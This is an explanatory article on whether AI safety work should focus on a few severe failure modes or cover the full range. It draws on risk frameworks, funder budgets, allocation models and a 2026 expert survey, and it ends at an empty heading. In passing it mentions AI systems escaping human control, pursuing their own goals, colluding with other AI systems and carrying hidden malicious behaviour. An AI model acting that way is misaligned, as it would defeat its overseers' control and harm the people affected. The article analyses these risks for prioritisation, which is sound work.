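# Should AI safety work concentrate on a few high-harm failure modes or cover them all?

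## What is the choice between a focused and a comprehensive safety programme?

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through a system's own errors, people's misuse of it, or its wider effects on society. There are far more possible harms than the available people and money can address. Some funders, companies and governments therefore put most of their effort into the few dangers they expect to be worst, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Others try to cover the whole range, down to biased lending software and chatbots that lonely users come to depend on.

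A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which an AI system, or its use, can cause harm, such as a chatbot coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. The usual measure for comparing failure modes is *expected harm*, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possible harms (Σ pᵢhᵢ). Suppose one failure mode has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 100, so its expected harm is 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 deaths a year. A second is certain to kill 500 people every year. The first is about twice as bad on this measure, even though it kills nobody in 89 years out of 100. Similarly, *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences.

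A *focused programme* limits safety work to a short list of failure modes, chosen for their expected harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, comes close. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and wanted it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added that danger might one day come from the models themselves. The inclusion of fraud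 shows that the list was based on relevance to security and crime as well as expected harm. The change may also be smaller than it looked, because the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its focus had been on security from the start.

A *comprehensive programme* aims to identify and address the whole range of failure modes. For example, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) offers organisations of any size, in any sector, voluntary guidance on managing "the many risks of AI". Such a programme can still set priorities. NIST tells organisations to treat their highest risks most urgently and thoroughly, and to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable. A programme's scope can also narrow over time. In July 2025 the White House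 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST is now revising it.

### How long the full list is

The AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain, is probably the best inventory of what can go wrong with AI. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository* how they searched the literature for frameworks that classify AI risks, asked experts what they had missed, copied out each risk with its supporting quotation, and then adjusted a set of categories until the risks fitted. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. The database had more than 1,700 entries by December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the current total comes from 74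 frameworks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The last column below gives the share of frameworks that discussed each domain when the database covered 65 frameworks.

| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
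| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared picture of reality | 46% |
| Malicious actors | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; fraud and scams; cyberattacks and weapons | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
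| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

The same list includes a terrorist who uses AI to develop a biological weapon, an AI system that escapes human control, a scammer impersonating someone's relative, a model that leaks medical records, and a user who grows emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Some entries are less familiar. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Multi-agent risks" arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or by setting off a chain of failures. "AI welfare" concerns how people should treat AI systems if some turn out to be sentient.

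The figure of 1,700 exaggerates the number of distinct failure modes. The researchers recorded each risk as its source presented it, and 63% of the 65 frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination, so the same risk appears many times in different words. The 24 subdomains are a better measure of breadth, but they overlap too. For example, an AI system that helps someone synthesise a pathogen belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities".

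Frameworks in the 65-document version covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 19. Only 3% mentioned AI welfare, and 5% mentioned multi-agent risks. These shares don't measure how dangerous each risk is. Competitive dynamics makes up about 1% of the entries, yet in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts rated it level with dangerous capabilities as the most severe of all.

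### Where the choice arises

Funders, companies, legislators and researchers all face this choice, and they can reasonably reach different answers from the same evidence. Only some can divide their effort finely. Many harms lie outside a given actor's power, and a gap in coverage matters much less when somebody else will fill it.

A funder has the most freedom, because it can split its budget into hundreds of grants and change the split every year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says its AI fund aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and help society prepare for major advances. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists more than 570 grants so far. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which also describes a deliberately diversified approach with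 no single theory of how to make AI go well. A funder can thus focus on a few harms while supporting many methods of preventing them. EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, has made a similar choice for its new Transformative AI Fund, where it expects only a small minority of grants to go to topics other than catastrophic risk.

Ten American foundations chose broad coverage in October 2025. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) sets out five years of funding across democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Focused and broad funders affect each other's choices. A funder who can count on others to pay for work on jobs and copyright gives up less by ignoring those issues.

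Companies have less scope to be comprehensive when they decide what to test before releasing a model. A developer can measure in a laboratory whether its model gives useful help to someone building a weapon, but it cannot run a pre-release test for mass unemployment or an arms race between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and geopolitical conflict, and concludes that many lie outside the control of model developers. NIST adds that developers often do not know how customers will use a system. These limits give a company a decent reason to test for a short list of risks, but they are a poor reason for anyone else to adopt that list. The large developers' lists consist mostly of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

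For a legislator the decision is closer to yes or no, because a harm either falls within the scope of a law or does not. California chose a narrow scope in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which an advanced model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This kind of cut-off is called a *severity threshold*. The damage must also come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate AI-assisted scams that together cost $2 billion would not qualify. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

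The European Union's AI Act has a far broader purpose. Article 1, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, covers health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. A law this broad needs many standards and support measures, presumably more than a narrower one would. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. According to the Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place.

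An individual researcher can do serious work on only one or two problems at a time, so comprehensive coverage has to come from the field as a whole. The researcher's choice should depend on how important a problem is, how well it suits their skills, and how many others are already working on it. Forethought, a research group that has studied AI-enabled coups, argues that research into very neglected and important topics has a surprisingly strong track record. If every researcher picked the top failure mode from the same ranking, too many would work on that one and nobody would work on the rest, even if the ranking were right.

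### The best case for each side

The argument for focus starts from the fact that some harms are far worse than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes local failures, such as a regional power cut, from catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of humanity and from existential disasters that permit no recovery. A budget that treated these alike would spend much of its money on the least serious. Timing strengthens the argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that it may be too late to act if people wait for more advanced systems. A biased lending model may do lasting harm to the people it turns down, but it generates complaints and lawsuits, and society can try again, whereas an engineered pandemic offers no such chance to learn. Even NIST, which does not advocate a short list of risks, cautions that trying to eliminate risk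 entirely can waste scarce resources.

Advocates of breadth doubt that anyone can rank the risks well enough to justify dropping most of them. NIST notes that a failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low. Many of the harms that a short list leaves out are also already happening. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies technology and society, cited bias scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK when he criticised the AI Security Institute's new remit. He told reporters that the pared-back approach "risks leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that neglect could turn the public against AI. Small harms may also be hard to separate from large ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, who write about catastrophic risks, describe how small-scale examples of each danger might escalate into catastrophe,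 and suggest that severe misuse could destabilise society and make other risks more likely.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions: which harms are largest, where extra effort does the most good, and who will take responsibility for whatever a programme leaves out.

The value of further work on a failure mode depends on its *marginal cost-effectiveness*, the harm that the next unit of money or labour prevents. Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk-management standard, ISO 31000, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Coefficient Giving has historically used a different rule, under which the next dollar should do about as much good in one area as in any other. The two rules can conflict. Suppose that one failure mode has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths a year and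 another 1,000. A hundred teams already work on the first, and a further $1 million there would prevent 2 deaths. Almost nobody works on the second, where the same sum would prevent 20. The money would do more good on the second, even though its expected harm is a tenth as large. With different numbers, the largest harm could easily be the most cost-effective to work on as well, but this has to be checked.

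Who should handle a harm is a separate question from how serious it is. Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on checking that organisations adopt AI safely. Birtwistle replied that it was unclear whether a plan to address such harms still existed. Both men could agree that biological weapons are the greater danger and still disagree about the institute's remit, since their dispute is about whether the other arrangements are real and adequate.

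Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about responsibility separately from severity. They defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm occur. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public most vulnerable, so the people most exposed to a gap in coverage are not the ones best placed to close it.

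Health planners have debated a similar choice for decades. They rank diseases by burden, the total health a population loses to each one, and then argue over whether to fund *vertical programmes*, which target one or a few diseases with their own staff and money, or *horizontal programmes*, which build up general services that treat many conditions. Planners can count past deaths from a disease, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so it is unclear how far their experience applies to AI safety.

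## How should a limited safety budget be divided?

Suppose a funder has split its money among several failure modes, and then learns that another $1 million for work on cyberattacks would prevent twice as much harm as the last $1 million it gave to work on biological weapons. It should move some money from biological weapons to cyberattacks. As it does, each extra dollar for cyberattack work will prevent less harm, because the best projects usually get money first. The last dollar still going to biological weapons work will prevent more, because the funder will have cut its weakest grants. The funder should stop when the next dollar would prevent the same amount of harm in every area it funds. A failure mode should get nothing if even the first dollar spent on it would prevent less harm than that.

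This rule determines how many failure modes get funded as well as how the budget is split among them. Both depend heavily on how fast *diminishing returns* set in, meaning how quickly each further unit of effort on the same problem achieves less than the one before. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, so the best anyone can do is see how the answer changes under different assumptions.

### A worked example

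Suppose a funder has 60 units of money to divide among five failure modes, A to E, with expected harms of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4. Spending x units on one of them multiplies its harm by exp(−x/20), so each 14 units or so halves the harm that remains.

The next unit of money spent on a failure mode prevents about a twentieth of the harm that remains there. (If the harm starts at H, the marginal return after spending x is (H/20)exp(−x/20).) The best split equalizes marginal returns across the failure modes it funds, so it leaves the same harm in each. The funder spends on A alone until its harm falls to 20, the same as B's, then on both until each is down to 10, and then on A, B and C together until the money runs out. If r is the harm left in each of these three, the spending on each is 20 ln(H/r), and the total is 60 when r is about 8.4. D and E start below 8.4, so they get nothing.

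| Split of the budget | A | B | C | D | E | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 39.3 | 17.3 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 35.3 |
| In proportion to harm | 36 | 12 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 36.9 |
| Everything on A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.0 |
| Even | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 54.9 |

The same pattern appears in education. *Bridging MOOCs, Smart Teaching, and AI-Assisted Learning* (2025) calculates how to divide teaching support among the gaps in what students have mastered. With an exponential response, every gap that gets support ends up the same size, and gaps already smaller than that get none.

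Putting everything on the largest harm is clearly better than an even split. But the proportional split, which funds all five harms, leaves only 1.6 more harm than the best split. A comprehensive programme can therefore be nearly as good as a focused one if it spends little on small harms. The exact cut-off for funding a harm matters even less. If the funder dropped C and shared its money between A and B, the harm left would rise from 35.3 to 35.5.

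Funders with larger budgets should cover more failure modes. A funder with less than 22 units should spend them all on A. Funding for B should start at a budget of 22, C at 50, D at 80 and E at 113. With 200 units, all five get money (about 72, 50, 36, 26 and 17), and the remaining harm is about 8. Two funders who agree about every risk should therefore fund different lists if one is much richer than the other.

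The best division also depends on what others have spent. If a larger funder has already put 40 units into A, the harm from A is down to about 8, and a newcomer with 10 units should give all of them to B. The newcomer would be wrong to copy the larger funder's list, even though that list was right when the funder made it.

### How the returns curve changes the answer

If returns were constant, meaning each dollar spent on a failure mode prevented as much harm as the last, the whole budget should go to the failure mode where a dollar prevents the most harm, at least until there was none of it left to prevent. A small donor is in roughly this position. Giving $5,000 to a field that spends millions won't noticeably lower its returns, so the donor may as well fund the single best option and let larger funders spread their money across several.

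Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, also find that which disasters a society should prevent depends on how the cost of reducing each risk changes as more of it is removed. If each further reduction of the same size costs about as much as the one before, society should partly avert at most one catastrophe and either fully avert or ignore each of the others. If the first reduction is almost free and the last is prohibitively expensive, society should put some effort into averting every catastrophe.

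Start-up costs favour a shorter list. A team that wants to test models for help with biological weapons needs biologists, secure facilities and probably access to classified information before it can reduce any risk. If starting work on each failure mode in the example costs 5 units, on top of the spending that reduces harm, the best plan is to work on A and B only. At 10 units each, the best plan is to work on A alone. Even half a unit would rule out C, which was barely worth including without start-up costs. An organisation that has already paid these costs can reasonably work on more failure modes than a new one should take on at first.

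Theory gives some reason to expect steeply diminishing returns in research. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, models the expected benefit of working on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Suppose a problem might take anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million then adds a one-in-three chance of success. Going from $10 million to $100 million adds the same chance but costs ten times as much, and going from $100 million to $1 billion costs ten times as much again. In a related post, Cotton-Barratt writes that expected benefits in such cases grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources.

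Returns are no longer logarithmic if part of the work is slow and predictable. A post from the Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one repetitive part of known size. A budget smaller than the cost of the repetitive part has no chance of finishing the task, so that part acts as a start-up cost.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

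People choosing between problems rarely have a returns curve, so many score each problem on its importance, its *tractability* (how much progress a given amount of extra effort would bring) and its *neglectedness* (how little effort it already receives). 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, takes this approach in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It thinks that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact by more than 100.

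The method splits marginal cost-effectiveness into three factors. Importance is the harm prevented by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases resources, which is larger when current spending is small. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the harm that one more dollar prevents.

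How much weight neglectedness deserves depends on how returns change as a field grows. If returns are logarithmic, tractability stays fixed, and an extra dollar does half as much good each time total spending doubles. Cotton-Barratt derives a formula of this kind, in which tractability is the chance of success gained from a given proportional increase in resources. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that many other risks have only tens of people working on them. Under logarithmic returns, with equal importance and tractability, an extra person in a field of 50 would do 20 times as much good as an extra person in a field of 1,000. The smaller field would still be as good a choice if its problem were a twentieth as important.

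In the worked example, by contrast, the marginal return is always a twentieth of the remaining harm, no matter how many people have worked on the problem. Past work matters only because it has already reduced the harm. A funder who estimated the remaining harm and then gave a problem extra credit because few people work on it would be counting its neglectedness twice.

The three factors are a rough guide for comparing whole fields, but a poor substitute for assessing a particular grant. A funder that can estimate directly what the next $1 million would achieve doesn't need to know the total size of the problem or how many people are working on it. A problem may also be neglected because others have examined it and decided it was hopeless, or because the field is too small to have got past its start-up costs.

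### When the numbers are uncertain

A funder that has to commit all its money now and cares only about expected harm can base its split on the expected size of each harm, even when the actual size is uncertain. If A's harm has an equal chance of being 10 or 110, its expected harm is still 60, so the best split is the same as before.

This no longer holds if the funder can learn something before it spends. Suppose the funder knows that one of A and B has a harm of 60 and the other 20, but not which. Each then has an expected harm of 40, and the best plan is to put about 29 units on each and 2 on C, which leaves an expected harm of 37.8. A funder who knew the answer could reduce it to 35.3. Finding out would be worth nearly 6 units, about a tenth of the budget. This is the main economic case for surveys that ask experts to rank failure modes, provided the experts know the answer.

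Uncertainty about tractability has a much larger effect. If work on A has an even chance of being useless or twice as effective as in the original example, and nothing else changes, its average effectiveness stays the same. But the best split becomes about 23 on A, 25 on B, 11 on C and 1 on D. The largest harm now gets less money than the second largest, because a large budget for A would be wasted if the work can't succeed, and fairly little money is needed if it can.

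Loss of control over AI may be a case like this, since people disagree about whether current research will apply to much more capable systems. Spending in stages is probably the sensible response, because a modest early investment can show whether work on the problem helps at all. That only works if researchers can tell whether they are making progress.

Noisy estimates are also a problem because the item at the top of a ranking is more likely than the others to be there by mistake. 80,000 Hours describes a comparison of health treatments that first shaped its thinking. Mistakes in the original analysis overstated the best result, though the top treatments stayed on top after the correction. Estimates of AI risk involve far more guesswork than trials of medicines do, so a funder should expect work on its top-ranked failure mode to do somewhat less good than estimated.

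### How large the budget should be

A larger safety budget should cover more failure modes, so how to divide it depends partly on how much society should spend in total. The best-known attempt to work out that total is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones treats AI as a single hazard that might kill everyone and asks how much consumption people should give up to reduce that risk.

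His formula for the risk after spending has the same shape as the worked example:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α is the effectiveness of the spending when N people each contribute x. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, the usual figure in US regulation, and gives no weight to future generations.

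On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It is this high, even though the reduction is small, because people value their lives highly compared with their incomes. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

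The answer moves a lot with the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Those runs correspond to D and E in the worked example, where even the first dollar does too little to be worth spending.

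The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which is assumed, not measured. The $10 million value of a life is also open to dispute. According to 80,000 Hours, some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. The higher figure makes sense for a government deciding what its own citizens would pay to be safer. A philanthropist who could spend the money anywhere should compare AI safety with the best alternative.

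Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a similarly large number using a different method. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if it accepts the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for his scepticism about such dangers. But their figure is the value of removing the danger completely, so it is a poor guide to what a realistic safety programme could achieve for the money. Jones's estimate is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for work that only partly succeeds.

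Both estimates affect how many failure modes a funder should cover, though neither divides the money among them. In most scenarios, Jones's model supports spending one per cent of US GDP, or roughly $290 billion a year. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025. A society that spent anything like Jones's figure would run into diminishing returns on its top priorities, so it should cover many failure modes. A funder with today's budgets has less reason to spread its money that widely.

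The newest work in this line, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), is about timing. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month sprint towards systems that outperform top experts. In the reference case, safety gets 5% of the computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Shifting more computing power from customers to safety and using it early cuts that chance to 51%. Early safety work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against all the danger still to come, whereas work done in the final month protects against very little. The percentages describe an assumed scenario, and the only danger in the model is misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument for acting early should also apply to other failure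 modes where knowledge accumulates and the danger grows.

### When catastrophes interact

The worked example treats the five harms as separate, but some catastrophes would make the others irrelevant. If an AI takeover killed everyone in 2035, it would not matter whether lending software was fair in 2040. Some people conclude that the worst catastrophe should come before everything else.

How much this matters depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Harms that would come after it lose 1% of their weight under Jones's baseline risk of 1%, and three-quarters under Gan's 75%. Harms that occur before it lose nothing. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can therefore ignore the adjustment, while someone who thinks it is probable has a strong reason to discount long-term work on lesser harms.

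High risk is an argument for covering more of the lethal failure modes. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the other as well raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Solving one problem makes the other more valuable to solve, because there is little use in escaping one danger if the other kills everyone. If each danger had a 5% chance instead, the gains would be 4.75 and 5 points, so solving one would barely change the value of solving the other.

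The threat of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can make it more valuable to prevent other catastrophes, whereas the threat of one that kills everyone makes it less valuable. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, two disasters are certain to happen unless society pays to prevent them, and each would halve future consumption. If people faced only one, they would give up 33% of consumption to avert it. If they faced both, they would give up 40% to avert one, because the other disaster will leave them poorer and poorer people feel each further loss more.

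Paying for prevention also makes people poorer, so averting one catastrophe makes it harder to justify paying to avert the next. People in the example would give up 60% of consumption to avert both disasters, not 80%. If each costs 35% to avert, either one passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but society does best to avert exactly one. Working down a ranked list can go wrong for the same reason. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which the first is the best one to avert if society averts only one, but the best plan overall is to avert only the other two.

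"Averting Catastrophes" (2015) also makes rough estimates for seven real dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The list does not include AI. By those estimates, a moderately risk-averse society should avert all but climate change and earthquakes. A more risk-averse society should avert climate change too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

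These results apply to spending that takes a noticeable share of the economy, as AI safety would at the levels Jones recommends. At present it costs far too little to make anybody noticeably poorer, so the ordinary rule of equal marginal returns is a good enough guide.

### Valuing research years and careers

Some people have tried to estimate the value of particular safety programmes instead of whole budgets. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that measure research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs, named after the quality-adjusted life years that health economists use to compare treatments. One QARY is a year of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to trick with hostile inputs). A year on a more relevant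 topic counts for more than one QARY, and a year by a student usually counts for less. The models also discount research by 20% for each year of delay, so one year of work today is worth about six years of work eight years from now.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three programmes for people who already work in machine learning. A social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs. A workshop at the same conference cost $110,000 and produced 360. A prize for detecting hidden malicious behaviour in models cost $65,000 and produced 26. The estimates per $1 million are roughly 29,000 QARYs for the social, 3,300 for the workshop and 390 for the prize.

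The figure for the social is an average and should not be read as a marginal return. A million dollars would pay for about 190 such events, but there are not 190 conferences like NeurIPS or enough researchers to fill them. The models were intended to support decisions rather than determine them.

QARYs don't avoid the problem of ranking failure modes either, because their relevance weights determine how much a year of work on one danger is worth compared with another. Those weights were the Center's own judgements. QARYs also leave out anything that isn't research, such as work on legislation, so they are a bad measure for choosing between technical and political ways of reducing the same risk.

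A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. An estimate from around 2023 found that one more person working on AI safety would avert 49 microdooms. It was based on the assumptions that 350 people worked in the field, that a workforce of 100,000 would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns were logarithmic. A simpler version, in which growing to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points and each person contributes equally, gives 10 microdooms per person.

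More recent counts show that the workforce has since grown to around 1,100, including people in non-technical jobs. With that number and the other logarithmic assumptions unchanged, one more person averts about 16 microdooms, a third of the earlier figure. The larger problem is that the calculation spreads an assumed total of 20 points over the workforce, without evidence that the total is right. Newer estimates of the value of a safety career also rely on assumptions that lack evidence. One from 2026 assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5%, and its author admits that nobody has measured this.

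A funder could in principle use microdooms to decide between failure modes, because the unit is the same for a rogue AI and an engineered pandemic. But microdooms exclude harms short of existential catastrophe, so a funder who used no other measure would have chosen a focused programme before calculating anything.

### The case for widening Open Philanthropy's focus

A May 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, used estimates of this kind to argue that the funder (now Coefficient Giving) concentrated too much on AI systems escaping human control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever humans can. The essay estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 5.7% if AGI arrives by 2070, and the chance of one from other AI-related causes, such as a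 nuclear war or pandemic that AI makes more likely, at 6.0%.

They started with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which implied a 17% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100. Dividing this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gave a 26% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, assuming that no such catastrophe happens if it comes later or never. They then built a tree of scenarios that differed in how intensely developers competed, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the systems shared human goals. For each branch, they judged how likely a catastrophe was to involve loss of control and whether humanity could recover.

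In the resulting estimates, loss of control accounts for only 35% of catastrophes but is much harder to recover from. The near-tie depends on the authors' judgement that humanity would fail to recover from about a third of the other catastrophes. Their estimates for individual scenarios were as low as a fifth. If the share were a fifth for all of them, their 6.0% would drop to about 3.4%, and loss of control would clearly be the larger danger. The authors acknowledged that they used single numbers instead of ranges and did not have time to test their main claims thoroughly.

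Even if the two halves are equal, they may not deserve equal money. Loss of control is arguably one failure mode, while "everything else" is several. If the other 6.0 points came from six separate dangers of 1 point each, then under the worked example's returns curve, the first 35 units of money should all go to loss of control, which would remain the largest single harm until then. But if one kind of work reduced all six dangers at once, they would count as a single harm of 6.0, and the first money should go there instead. So the way people group failure modes can change the split as much as the probabilities do.

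The authors gave a reason to think that extra money would achieve a lot. Open Philanthropy already funded both AI safety and biosecurity, so they considered it the best-placed organisation to work where the two meet. They suggested tighter rules on using AI in research that could also help people make weapons, and nuclear policies that give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. However, other funders already work on nuclear war and pandemics, and the authors did not estimate what an additional dollar would achieve in any of these areas.

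Opinion has since moved somewhat toward the essay's position. Coefficient Giving's stated aims for its AI fund now go beyond preventing catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems includes both loss of control and the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power.

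## How do experts rank AI failure modes, and how reliable are the rankings?

Dividing a budget by expected harm requires an estimate of how much harm each failure mode will do. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so most rankings rely on expert judgement. In the most detailed ranking, a survey from June 2026, the top five risks have almost equal scores. This may not support comprehensive programmes, because the survey's method could have produced close scores even if some of the risks were far worse than others.

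### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, then answer again. This lets them correct misunderstandings and learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

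The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to privacy and democratic norms. A substantial harm could mean 1 to 99 deaths, a severe one up to a million, and a catastrophic one more than a million. A financial loss of over $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic.

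Each expert did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts in the field |
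|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% | 71 |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The researchers warn against combining the estimates this way, because catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel for a combined probability.

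Mitigation lowered the average severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and changed the order. Environmental harm was not in the top five by severity, but it tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at a 12% chance of catastrophe. Inequality and unemployment tied with power centralisation at 11%. A funder who expects governments to act on AI should therefore have a somewhat different list from one who expects them to do nothing. The figure for environmental harm is less reliable than most, though, because only 34 experts rated it, the fewest for any risk.

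The chance of catastrophe dropped by about 58% for competitive dynamics, 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralisation, but this doesn't establish that competitive dynamics is the easiest to fix. The experts had to imagine the mitigations for themselves, and nobody asked what those would cost. A fall of ten percentage points might be worth $100 million but not $1 trillion. The study also can't distinguish risks that are easier to reduce from risks that started higher and had further to fall.

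### Why the top scores are so close

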